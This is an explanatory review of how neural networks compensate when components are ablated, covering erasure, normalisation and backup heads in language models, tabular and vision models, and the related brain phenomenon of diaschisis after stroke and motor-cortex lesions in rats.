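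Some later evidence suggests that dropout may even work against one form of cancellation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers write into the residual stream during ordinary forward passes, with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in both families may be the reason. The evidence for this is weak, because it rests on only two families, which differ from the other five in more than dropout. The cancellation also develops during training, at least in the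 OLMo models whose checkpoints they examined. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of its training, and the first signs after 21%.

Self-repair is puzzling because it can arise without dropout, and nobody ablates layers while a model is in normal use, so the capacity to withstand ablation seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this capacity may help during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, a network that can compensate for the damage will do better as training continues. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. They did not measure whether or how often training breaks components in this way. They also mention superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as an alternative explanation that others have proposed.

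Natural dropout would mainly explain takeover. An MLP that lowers the logit of the favoured token affects the prediction on every prompt, whether or not the model is damaged, so it may have a use in the intact model, such as correcting overconfidence. Its contribution to self-repair could then be a side effect. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the erasing MLPs recalibrate predictions in this way, because testing this would have required looking at more tokens than the most likely one.

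### What whole layers and one logit leave out

The experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair for single heads in several models and on general text, so it is not confined to factual recall, but the 70% figure may well apply only there. On general text, self-repair was so noisy that expressing it as a fraction of a head's direct effect often gave extreme values with no useful meaning.

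Ablating a whole attention layer removes many heads at once, so it doesn't show which of them the later layers compensate for. It also doesn't show which heads in layer 20 respond, whether the same heads respond on every prompt, or what they detect in the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues list these as open questions.

A single logit is also a narrow measure of recovery. The right answer's logit may return to 70% of its former value while the logits of other tokens stay disturbed or information the model needs for later words remains missing.

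Ahmad and colleagues raise a different problem with the method. McGrath and colleagues calculated a layer's direct effect by passing its output straight through the final unembedding, although in the intact model most layers' outputs first go through many other layers. This readout becomes less reliable the further a layer is from the end of the network. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. If they are right, some compensation in earlier layers may have gone unnoticed because it changed what later layers received without directly changing the logit.

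### Tabular models

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, looked for self-repair in transformers that work on tables instead of text. A tabular foundation model receives a whole table at once, with the answers filled in for some rows, and predicts the rest without changing its weights. The study covered six models, including three versions of TabPFN, and tested them mainly on 49 classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a bank customer will leave.

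A model that still performs well after losing a layer may have repaired the loss, or the layer may have contributed nothing. Performance at the final output cannot distinguish the two. Rezaei Balef and colleagues therefore trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its output into a prediction, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They then skipped one layer and measured performance after every later one. If performance drops just after the skipped layer and then recovers, the later layers have made up for the loss.

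Performance generally recovered when middle or later layers were skipped, most clearly in the second version of TabPFN, but typically not when an early layer was skipped. The exceptions were TabICL and LimiX-2M, which were less affected by losing early layers. Both process the table more heavily before the first of these layers, which leaves less for that layer to do. The pattern was the same for tasks with more than two classes and for tasks that require predicting a number, although for number prediction the final layers of the TabPFN models also mattered.

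This looks much like the language model's profile, in which ablating early layers did large damage and compensation was strongest in the middle layers. But McGrath and colleagues measured changes in individual layers' contributions to one logit, while Rezaei Balef and colleagues saw performance recover, which doesn't show that any later layer changed what it does.

Recovery may not require such a change. If every layer improves the prediction by roughly the same procedure, a model that skips one layer is one step behind, and the remaining steps may be enough to catch up. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times in a row. It had about a fifth of the parameters of a model with six different layers but performed almost as well. A single layer that ran only once did clearly worse. If the larger models work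 similarly, they recover because many layers do overlapping work, not through erasure or because a dedicated backup takes over.

The decoders are another reason for caution, because Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained each one on the outputs of an intact model. Some of the drop after a skipped layer may therefore come from the decoder failing on unfamiliar input, even though the information is still there.

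### Joint knockouts in a vision model

Single ablations can also be misleading in image models when blocks do overlapping work. MambaVision classifies images with attention blocks and with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated blocks in the smallest version of the model in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. Ablating one of its 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six single losses. Ablating all six Mamba blocks together lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of their single losses.

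Large disturbances might add up this way whatever the blocks do. To check, Kousar and Zia disturbed the same blocks by the same amount but shuffled the numbers within each disturbance, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Across three sizes of the model, the shuffled disturbances together did 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, even when the shuffling preserved how the disturbances in different blocks lined up. The real ablations together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of theirs. Most of the extra damage therefore depends on what the blocks contribute.

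The control results were different for pairs of blocks. Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs of attention blocks whose joint ablation did the most extra damage, and in three of them the shuffled disturbances did about as much extra damage. They describe the result for whole groups as compensation, but they measured only the model's final output, not what each block added to it. Several blocks may supply the same evidence for an answer, in which case losing one would rarely change the model's top prediction even if the others didn't respond to the loss.

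## Whether compensating components switch on or were opposing all along

When an ablation does less harm than the component's direct effect predicts, something later in the model has offset part of the loss. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The final normalisation may amplify whatever is left in the residual stream. A later component may have been cancelling part of the ablated component's output, and now cancels less. Or a later component may use spare capacity to take over the ablated component's function.

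An experimenter can draw different conclusions from the knockout depending on which explanation is right. McGrath and colleagues show this with toy models of cancelling and takeover. Repair by normalisation is a by-product of the arithmetic and has little to do with the task. Cancelling, takeover and normalisation can all happen in the same forward pass.

### Amplification by the final normalisation

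Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head and froze the output of every later component, so that only the normalisation could change. The normalisation alone restored a substantial part of the lost logit, although they had expected attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all self-repair.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP of each layer side by side, so only the final normalisation follows such a head. Call the divisor S in the intact model and S′ after the ablation. The correct token's logit is the residual stream divided by S and projected onto that token's direction in the unembedding. Ablation changes both the stream and the divisor, which gives

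Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here logit is the token's logit in the intact model, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the old divisor. If S′ equals S, the formula reduces to Δlogit = ΔDE and there is no repair. If S′ is smaller than S, the existing logit and the loss from ablation both grow by the same factor. A single head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the whole logit, so the net result is repair.

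A small change in the divisor can offset much of the loss from ablating a head. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a drop of about 2% in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the loss.

The divisor usually shrinks because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. A head's output therefore tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and removing it makes the stream shorter. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and points in a different direction, so it doesn't restore the length. Rushing and Nanda expect the effect to be strongest where the head has a high direct effect, since other components are probably predicting the right token there too.

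This kind of repair can only amplify evidence from other components. If the ablated head had been the only source of the correct token's logit, the formula would give almost no repair, no matter how much the divisor shrank.

To estimate how much normalisation contributes in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. They looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. On average, across many layers of several models, normalisation made up for about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

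They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. On many tokens the normalisation repair was larger than the head's direct effect, and the raw fractions were too extreme to average, so they capped each one between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restores about 30% of the loss on a typical token, or that it restores all of the loss on about 30% of tokens and very little on the others. The paper also describes the figure first as a share of the direct effect and later as a share of self-repair, which can be very different amounts. If later parts of the model made up for 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation accounted for 30% of the direct effect, then normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

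### Erasure by a small number of neurons

Normalisation leaves much of the repair unexplained, and erasure accounts for some of the rest. Rushing and Nanda illustrate erasure with an early component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that responds to P by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating P removes x but also stops N from subtracting 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Their formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x, although no component has started to support the answer.

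This counts as erasure only if N depends on P. If some earlier component drove both P and N, their contributions would still have opposite signs, but ablating P would leave N unchanged and the logit would fall by the full x. Opposite signs in the intact model are therefore not enough to predict repair.

McGrath and colleagues had found erasure in whole MLPs. Rushing and Nanda looked at the individual neurons, starting with the final MLP of Pythia-160M. They ablated a head that comes just before that MLP, chose the 2% of tokens where the MLP repaired the most, and picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. Most of these neurons had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the opposing neurons. Choosing neurons this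 way exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the neuron with the largest increase is likely to be one that started out low.

In each of four models, a few neurons accounted for a large share of the self-repair. When one late head of Llama-7B was ablated, on more than 40% of the tokens the neuron that repaired most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In the other three models, most of the strongest repairing neurons normally lowered the correct logit. In Llama-7B only the top one did so on average, so erasure may explain less of the repair there.

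In the rest of the layer, roughly 60% of neurons hardly changed, and the other 40% made small changes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The neurons that did the most repair differed between prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten strongest repairing neurons on each of the tokens with the most repair, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. An experimenter therefore can't find a fixed set of erasing neurons for a head and ablate them along with it.

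### How much repair varies between tokens

Averages over many tokens make self-repair look more regular than it is. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of general text, and many late heads showed clear repair on average. They also plotted 5,000 single tokens for four heads of Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later parts of the model overcorrected, so the right answer's logit rose after the head was ablated.

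The other two heads showed no clear relation between a head's direct effect on a token and the change in that token's logit after ablation. One of them had large direct effects, so the lack of a relation suggests that the model repaired its loss almost completely. McGrath and colleagues had also found a weak relation when they ablated whole layers. The same result in single heads counts against Rushing and Nanda's earlier idea that the relation might be weak because removing a layer is so drastic. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

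### Spare capacity and iterative inference

Erasure can explain why opposition falls after an ablation, but not why a head that was doing little starts to help. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the iterative inference hypothesis is part of the explanation. On this view, the residual stream at each layer is a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces its error. Several heads can do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and writes a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter ablates the first head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

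The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this account. When Rushing and Nanda ran the model on more general text, they found cases where the backups copied names with nothing ablated. The backups therefore do the same work as the name movers in some contexts, but do little of it in the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues' labels describe the roles the heads play in one task, not two different kinds of head.

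In another test, the researchers fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. This shows that the same input can trigger both groups, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the backups received a stream without the name movers' output. Rushing and Nanda point out that the test amounts to zero-ablating everything in between.

They also found heads that respond to their own output. They recorded a head's output, added it to that head's input, and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and larger multiples of its output reduced its contribution further. The hypothesis predicts this if the output includes a signal that the head's task is complete. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

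Some heads don't seem to have substitutes. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the model does not repair the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads. They suggest that the model may have heads dedicated to this basic work because almost every text requires it. It is also hard to explain multi-step circuits with the hypothesis that each layer improves the same guess. In the name task, the heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from one of the names rather than copying a name themselves. The hypothesis may apply to heads that write answers but not to those that prepare information for other heads.

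### Correction in an intact model

If erasure causes self-repair, later layers should already cancel earlier ones when nothing is missing. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers oppose each other in five of seven model families, so such cancelling is common. MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling. Their output tends to oppose both the previous layer's MLP and the attention heads just before them, while attention layers tend to reinforce each other.

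Two layers can have opposite outputs without one responding to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that output. When they removed the output, the next layer began to write in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the earlier layers.

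A layer that only cancelled what it received would have written nothing related to the missing output, so release cannot fully explain the reversal. Perhaps both layers compute similar outputs from the earlier stream, and the second normally adds little. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole output creates a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the ordinary correction. They also measured only the direction of each layer's output, not whether it helped the model reach the right answer.

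The researchers calculated how the next layer responds to small changes along the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. It cancelled the change almost completely along some directions and added about half as much again along others. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For instance, at the last token of "1,808,202", one layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as possible sizes of the whole number, and the next would keep only "million".

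Layer-by-layer correction can't be the general cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 doesn't show it, yet GPT-2's backup heads are the best-known case of self-repair. Where the correction does occur, it is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mostly in later layers.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the compensating parts already respond to a component in the intact model, by a fixed amount per unit of its signal, rather than switching on after it is ablated. The ablation changes only the amount of signal they respond to.

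One study tested how instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge whether a statement is true. It paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the study calls the core, account for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The study then varied the core's signal and measured how other parts of the model responded.

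The dose λ is the core's position on their scale from +1, its normal value, to −1, its value on the opposite statement. If v is the value that an experimenter gives the core neuron, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one.

Conventional ablations can fall outside the normal range on this scale. For example, if a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal.

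To measure what a later unit does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replace its activation with the one it has on the opposite statement, with the core at the mirror-image setting. The unit's contribution E is how much the margin for the right verdict falls. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. Their law is a straight line:

E = own + γλ

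The constant *own* is the unit's contribution at dose zero, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. In the intact model the dose is 1, so the contribution is *own* + γ. If γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and the unit is called a counterweight. A unit with positive γ passes the core's signal on and is called a relay.

They tested 81 units that come after the core, including neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Past −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

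The count of 68 includes every unit whose slope is reliably different from zero, even if a straight line describes the unit badly. For one of these units, the line explains only 7% of the variance in the simplest version of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve with a quadratic term predicts responses at the new doses better than the line. They conclude that the response is smooth and nearly linear, which counts against a sharp switch in the units they tested.

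How they chose the units also limits the result. They searched the weights for units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, in any language, so they would have missed a backup that works through other words or through later components. They settled on the list before running any doses, which guards against picking units that happened to respond. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this list, as they acknowledge. The work is a preprint about one kind of judgement, read from a single token, and its code has not yet been released.

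They also found support in the weights for fixed responses. The better a unit's input weights line up with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This shows that the connection exists before any ablation, but a backup that takes over after an ablation would also rely on existing connections, because no weights change during a forward pass.

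The dose scale may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Resample ablation gives the core a different dose with each replacement text, and a unit with a steep slope will respond very differently each time. But Ahmad and colleagues have not shown that the noise disappears when the dose is fixed, because they tested their lines against averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, and Rushing and Nanda found the noise between single tokens.

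### Why one estimate is 30% and the other 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures come from different interventions. Resample ablation with unrelated text removes a head's output and usually shortens the residual stream. Swapping the core towards the opposite statement inserts an opposing signal without removing anything, which can shorten the stream at first but lengthens it once the signal is large enough. At the strongest dose, the streams in Gemma and Qwen were longer than normal for true statements, so normalisation weakened the remaining contributions instead of amplifying them.

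The figures are also shares of different quantities. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, normalisation amplifies the whole logit, including every component's contribution, and they compare this gain with one head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues ask how much of the change in a single unit's contribution amplification could explain. If the unit opposes the answer, amplification makes it oppose the answer more, so amplification can't explain why the unit came to oppose the answer less or to support it. The same ablation could therefore give a large share by one calculation and a tiny or negative share by the other.

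The 4.5% is the highest value among twelve checks on three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range where the law holds. At a dose of −1, the highest value was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion shrinks the stream and that studies using deletion need to control for normalisation, so they do not dispute the 30%.

### What the units contribute at dose zero

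A unit with a negative slope wasn't necessarily opposing the answer in the intact model. Suppose two units both have a γ of −0.4. If the first unit's own is 0, it contributes −0.4 in the intact model and nothing when the core's signal is gone, so its opposition has been released. If the second unit's own is +0.4, its contribution rises from 0 to +0.4, as a dormant backup's would. Both units follow the law and compensate by the same amount.

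A backup can take over gradually or switch on at a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues describe the threshold case when they argue that a component that switches on would stay at its resting level until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and would then rise. The value at dose zero can distinguish gradual takeover from release. At that dose the core has the same value on both statements, so whatever the unit contributes must come from information that reached it by other routes. A positive contribution would be support that doesn't depend on the core.

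Ahmad and colleagues feature one example neuron per model, and all of these neurons show release. The table gives their contributions, in logits, on the fitted lines.

| Neuron | Intact model (+1) | Core neutral (0) | Core reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral, layer 31 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |

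When the core is neutral, all four still oppose the right verdict, though less than before. At −1, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, and three of the four support the right one because they still oppose the core. Seen alone, their change from negative to positive might be mistaken for taking over the core's work.

The other 52 counterweights are more mixed. By Ahmad and colleagues' fitted values, 33 still oppose the right verdict at dose zero, so release is enough to explain their response. Another eight go from opposing it in the intact model to supporting it at dose zero. All eight are in Llama and contribute 0.003 logits or less at dose zero, while reversing the core in that model reduces support for the right verdict by about 2 logits per statement. The remaining eleven have negative slopes, but "opposing all along" describes them poorly because they already support the verdict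 in the intact model, some only barely, and support it more as the core weakens. The clearest example is part of an attention head in Mistral, whose contribution rises from about 0.22 to 0.30.

For this task, most of the compensation in the selected units looks like release, with some support. The term "counterweight" does not distinguish the two, because it describes how a unit responds to the core, not whether the unit helps or hurts the answer.

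### Whether the backup heads were dormant

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough to respond, and seven of them follow the law: five backup heads, the third name mover and head 10.7, which does copy suppression. All seven have negative slopes. Head 10.7 has the steepest, at −0.89, about seven times the next. The count of seven depends partly on how they set up the comparison, because all ten heads have reliable slopes with the set-up from the true-or-false task.

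The response of the other negative head, 11.10, did not fit a straight line at first. This head gets much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7, which was also changing. Once Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 too, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had found the same dependence when they ablated 10.7 and saw 11.10 suppress names more.

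Ahmad and colleagues conclude from the negative slopes that the backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active. Gong and colleagues, who developed CoAx to find the backup heads, describe them as dormant until the name movers are removed. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different quantities. Gong and colleagues count a head as perfectly dormant if ablating it in the intact model has no effect, while Ahmad and colleagues count a coupling as active if the head's contribution changes with the name movers' signal. A head can contribute nothing in the intact model and still respond to the first small reduction in that signal.

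In Gong and colleagues' results, the eight backup heads together already gave the right name a little support in the intact model and about three times as much without the name movers, and the change was gradual. This suggests that the backups were neither fully dormant nor, as a group, opposing the right name.

Ablating the name movers removes the inhibition that McDougall and colleagues found. The backups, which had not been opposing the right name, then begin to support it. Head 10.7, by contrast, opposes the right name in the intact model.

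Gong and colleagues zero-ablated three name movers and measured direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in two of them and measured total effects. These differences may explain why head 10.6, whose direct contribution tripled in the first experiment, had no reliable slope in the second. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out components that hardly respond to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their results are evidence against a sharp switch in most of the units they tested, but not against backups that take over gradually.

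## Diaschisis, and why silencing and destroying the same brain area can give different answers

In most of the language-model knockouts described so far, removing a component did less damage than its direct effect predicted, because later components offset part of the loss. Brain damage, however, can do more harm than the loss of one area explains, because intact areas that depended on the damaged one stop working properly. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this effect diaschisis.

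*A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* (Tataranu, 2025) traces the history of diaschisis. Von Monakow discussed the idea in 1897, named it in 1902 and kept revising it until 1914. In its mature form, the theory holds that a sudden injury deprives connected areas of input, so their function drops at once although their tissue is undamaged. The drop affects particular distant areas and spares vital functions. Function then returns in stages, following the nerve pathways that lead away from the injury. Von Monakow considered this recovery passive and thought it was better in young patients than in old ones or those with poor circulation. The signs of diaschisis are clearest after sudden injuries and may be absent when a lesion grows slowly.

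On this account, a patient regains an ability because the areas that always supported it start working normally again, and no other area has to learn it. An experimenter should therefore wait before testing, because an early test, done while intact areas are still depressed, exaggerates what the destroyed area did. If other areas take over with time, by contrast, as the theory of compensation holds, the experimenter should test at once, because a late test understates the destroyed area's role.

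Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, propose a mechanism that explains both why the depression occurs and why it ends. Long-range connections in the cortex are almost all excitatory, so a lesion mainly deprives distant areas of excitation. Neurons tend to keep excitation and inhibition in balance, and their synapses adjust over days to months to make up for the missing input, a process called homeostatic plasticity. In rats, the surviving cortex becomes more excitable after a stroke, even in the opposite hemisphere. In patients, receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA became less available between one and three months after a stroke, and the patients with the largest drop regained the most movement. The evidence is mixed, however, because one of the animal studies they review found no change in receptor density except close to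 the lesion.

### Crossed cerebellar diaschisis

The best-studied example is crossed cerebellar diaschisis. Each half of the cerebral cortex sends excitatory signals through the brainstem to the opposite half of the cerebellum. After a stroke in the left hemisphere, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the right half of the cerebellum. The two regions do not share a blood supply, so the blocked artery can't have caused the drop directly.

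*Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) pooled 66 brain-imaging studies with 3,021 patients. Across the 61 studies that assessed crossed cerebellar diaschisis, 49% of patients had it (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%), though a summary table in the same paper gives 51% for the same patients. Eight studies assessed diaschisis in the thalamus on the side of the stroke, and 52% of patients had it.

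Individual studies differ far more than the narrow interval suggests, with rates of crossed cerebellar diaschisis ranging from 16% to 91%. They differ partly because they used different scanners and different thresholds for calling an area depressed. The table gives pooled rates for all forms of diaschisis together.

| Imaging method | What it detects | Studies | Patients with diaschisis |
|---|---|---|---|
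| Arterial spin labelling MRI | Blood flow, from magnetically labelled blood | 4 | 67% |
| PET | Metabolism or blood flow, from a radioactive tracer | 14 | 58% |
| SPECT | Blood flow, from a radioactive tracer | 30 | 53% |
| CT perfusion | Blood flow | 10 | 49% |
| Functional MRI | Reduced activation | 3 | 42% |
| Contrast-enhanced perfusion MRI | Blood flow, from an injected contrast agent | 3 | 28% |

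The methods were also used on different patients, so the table doesn't rank them fairly. All three studies behind the lowest figure scanned patients within a week of the stroke, and none reported blockages of large arteries. Most of the PET studies scanned patients later. Among the studies that used arterial spin labelling, the one with large-artery strokes found diaschisis in 86% of patients, and the other three found it in 60%. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the pooled rate as an average over methods, patients and times since stroke that does not apply to any particular clinic.

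They also conclude that anatomical disconnection is the main cause. That is plausible, but their analysis hardly tests it, because they inferred it from the weak effects of age and stroke severity and did not compare patients by which pathways the stroke had cut.

### Activity at rest, responses during a task and coupling

Most of these scans measured blood flow or metabolism while the patient lay still. Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, warn against equating low flow or metabolism with abnormal neuronal firing, or with a change in how brain areas work together. An area can look normal on one of these measures and abnormal on another.

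A patient known as SM shows how much the task can matter. A car accident at 18 left him with visual agnosia, so he sees edges and colours normally but struggles to recognise objects. He named 61% of the objects in a set of pictures, and healthy people named 97%. When researchers cut each picture into four squares and shuffled the squares, he named 9% and healthy people about 80%. Scans showed a single lesion of about one cubic centimetre in his right hemisphere, although his difficulty was so severe that researchers had first suspected damage to both hemispheres.

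The matching area on the left looked normal in a scan that compared viewing objects with staring at a fixed point. But it responded abnormally when SM had to tell objects apart or saw some of them repeatedly. In *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025) recorded brain waves from SM and five healthy men of similar age while they looked at increasingly scrambled pictures. On the damaged side, SM's responses depended less on the scrambling than the other men's did, across most frequencies. On the intact side, this was true only of waves between 4 and 8 cycles per second.

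SM was 47 in this study, almost thirty years after the accident, so the abnormality in his left hemisphere has lasted too long to be the passing depression that von Monakow described. Neurologists now use "diaschisis" for lasting changes too. The accident may also have done slight damage on the left that no scan has picked up, and a study of one patient can't rule this out.

Coupling, or functional connectivity, is usually measured as the correlation between the activity of two areas over time. This correlation can disappear even when each area is as active as before. In the studies that Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure review, strokes weakened coupling between the hemispheres and strengthened it within each hemisphere, and both changes gradually reversed. In one group of patients, the stroke had damaged one of the brain's attention networks. Coupling fell between the left and right halves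 of a different, intact attention network, and the patients with the largest drop were the most likely to overlook one side of space. Six months later, coupling had returned to normal. Jia and colleagues left out studies that measured only coupling, so their 49% doesn't cover cases like this one.

### How well diaschisis predicts outcome

It is still uncertain whether patients with diaschisis recover less well. Jia and colleagues call it an open question whether diaschisis predicts long-term outcome once doctors know the patient's age, the initial severity of the stroke, the size of the dead tissue and whether blood flow was restored. Only six of their 66 studies scanned patients more than once, at intervals from three days to five years. Sheng and colleagues, from the same group, report more confidently a few months later that persistent crossed cerebellar diaschisis is associated with poorer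 outcomes. But a large stroke could cause both persistent diaschisis and a poor outcome without one causing the other.

Even the link between diaschisis and initial stroke severity is weak. In the pooled studies, diaschisis occurred in 52% of milder strokes and 55% of more severe ones, with widely overlapping margins of error. Only 16 studies reported severity.

Changes in coupling have predicted recovery somewhat better. In the work that Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure describe, these changes predicted the recovery of memory and language well, while the site of the lesion better predicted the recovery of vision and movement. Studies disagree about coupling within a hemisphere. In brain scans, increased coupling was associated with worse impairment, but in magnetic recordings of faster brain rhythms, increased coupling within the damaged hemisphere was associated with better recovery of movement.

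To infer function from a lesion, researchers need to know how much of the deficit diaschisis causes, not just whether it predicts the outcome. This is hard to learn from patients because scans usually start after the stroke and doctors cannot restore activity in the depressed area alone. In animals, researchers can record an area before and after removing its input, and can compare destroying that input with briefly silencing it.

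### A skill that survives the loss of motor cortex

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained rats to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern of movements that required no dexterity. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, then destroyed the motor cortex, the part of the cortex from which weak electrical stimulation triggers movement. The rats went on performing the task with exactly the same movements, according to Harvard Gazette's *creatures of habit* (2015). This puzzled the laboratory's members, who had assumed that learned movements need the motor cortex. The rats did need it to learn the task.

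In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, published the same year, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced the motor cortex instead of destroying it. They injected 100 nanolitres of a drug that mimics GABA into the forelimb area of five rats that had learned the task, and the learned pattern broke down severely. A researcher who saw only the drug experiment would conclude that the motor cortex produces the skill, while one who saw only the lesion experiment would conclude that it plays no part in performing it.

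Otchy and colleagues suggest that suddenly silencing the motor cortex disturbs other circuits that can do their work without it. Later work from the same laboratory supports the idea that the skill lies below the cortex. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, studied the inputs from the motor cortex and the thalamus to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select and sequence movements. Rats could not learn the task without the input from the motor cortex, but silencing that input after learning made no difference. When the researchers silenced the input from the thalamus, trained rats went back to pressing the lever as untrained rats do and could not relearn the pattern.

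This also narrows down how the drug could have disrupted the skill. The drug silences all of the motor cortex's output, while Wolff and colleagues silenced only the neurons that project to the striatum. The disruption probably came through one of the other connections, such as those to the brainstem.

A trained rat still has a use for its motor cortex, but a lesion experiment can reveal only the deficits that its task exposes. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) ran rats over an obstacle course repeatedly. Rats without motor cortex did as well as intact ones on many measures, but were clearly impaired when an obstacle unexpectedly collapsed.

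Dexterous movements are different, as Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette. Earlier researchers had mostly tested fine skills, found severe deficits after lesions, and generalised to all learned movement. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) used light to silence the cortex of mice that had learned to reach for a food pellet, grab it and eat it. The mice could not start the movement or froze partway through, though untrained movements of the same limb were unaffected. Guo and colleagues concluded that the skill requires the cortex. Sudden silencing alone cannot establish this, for the reason Otchy and colleagues give, but lesion evidence supports their conclusion, because rats that lose their motor cortex have lasting trouble grasping with the paw.

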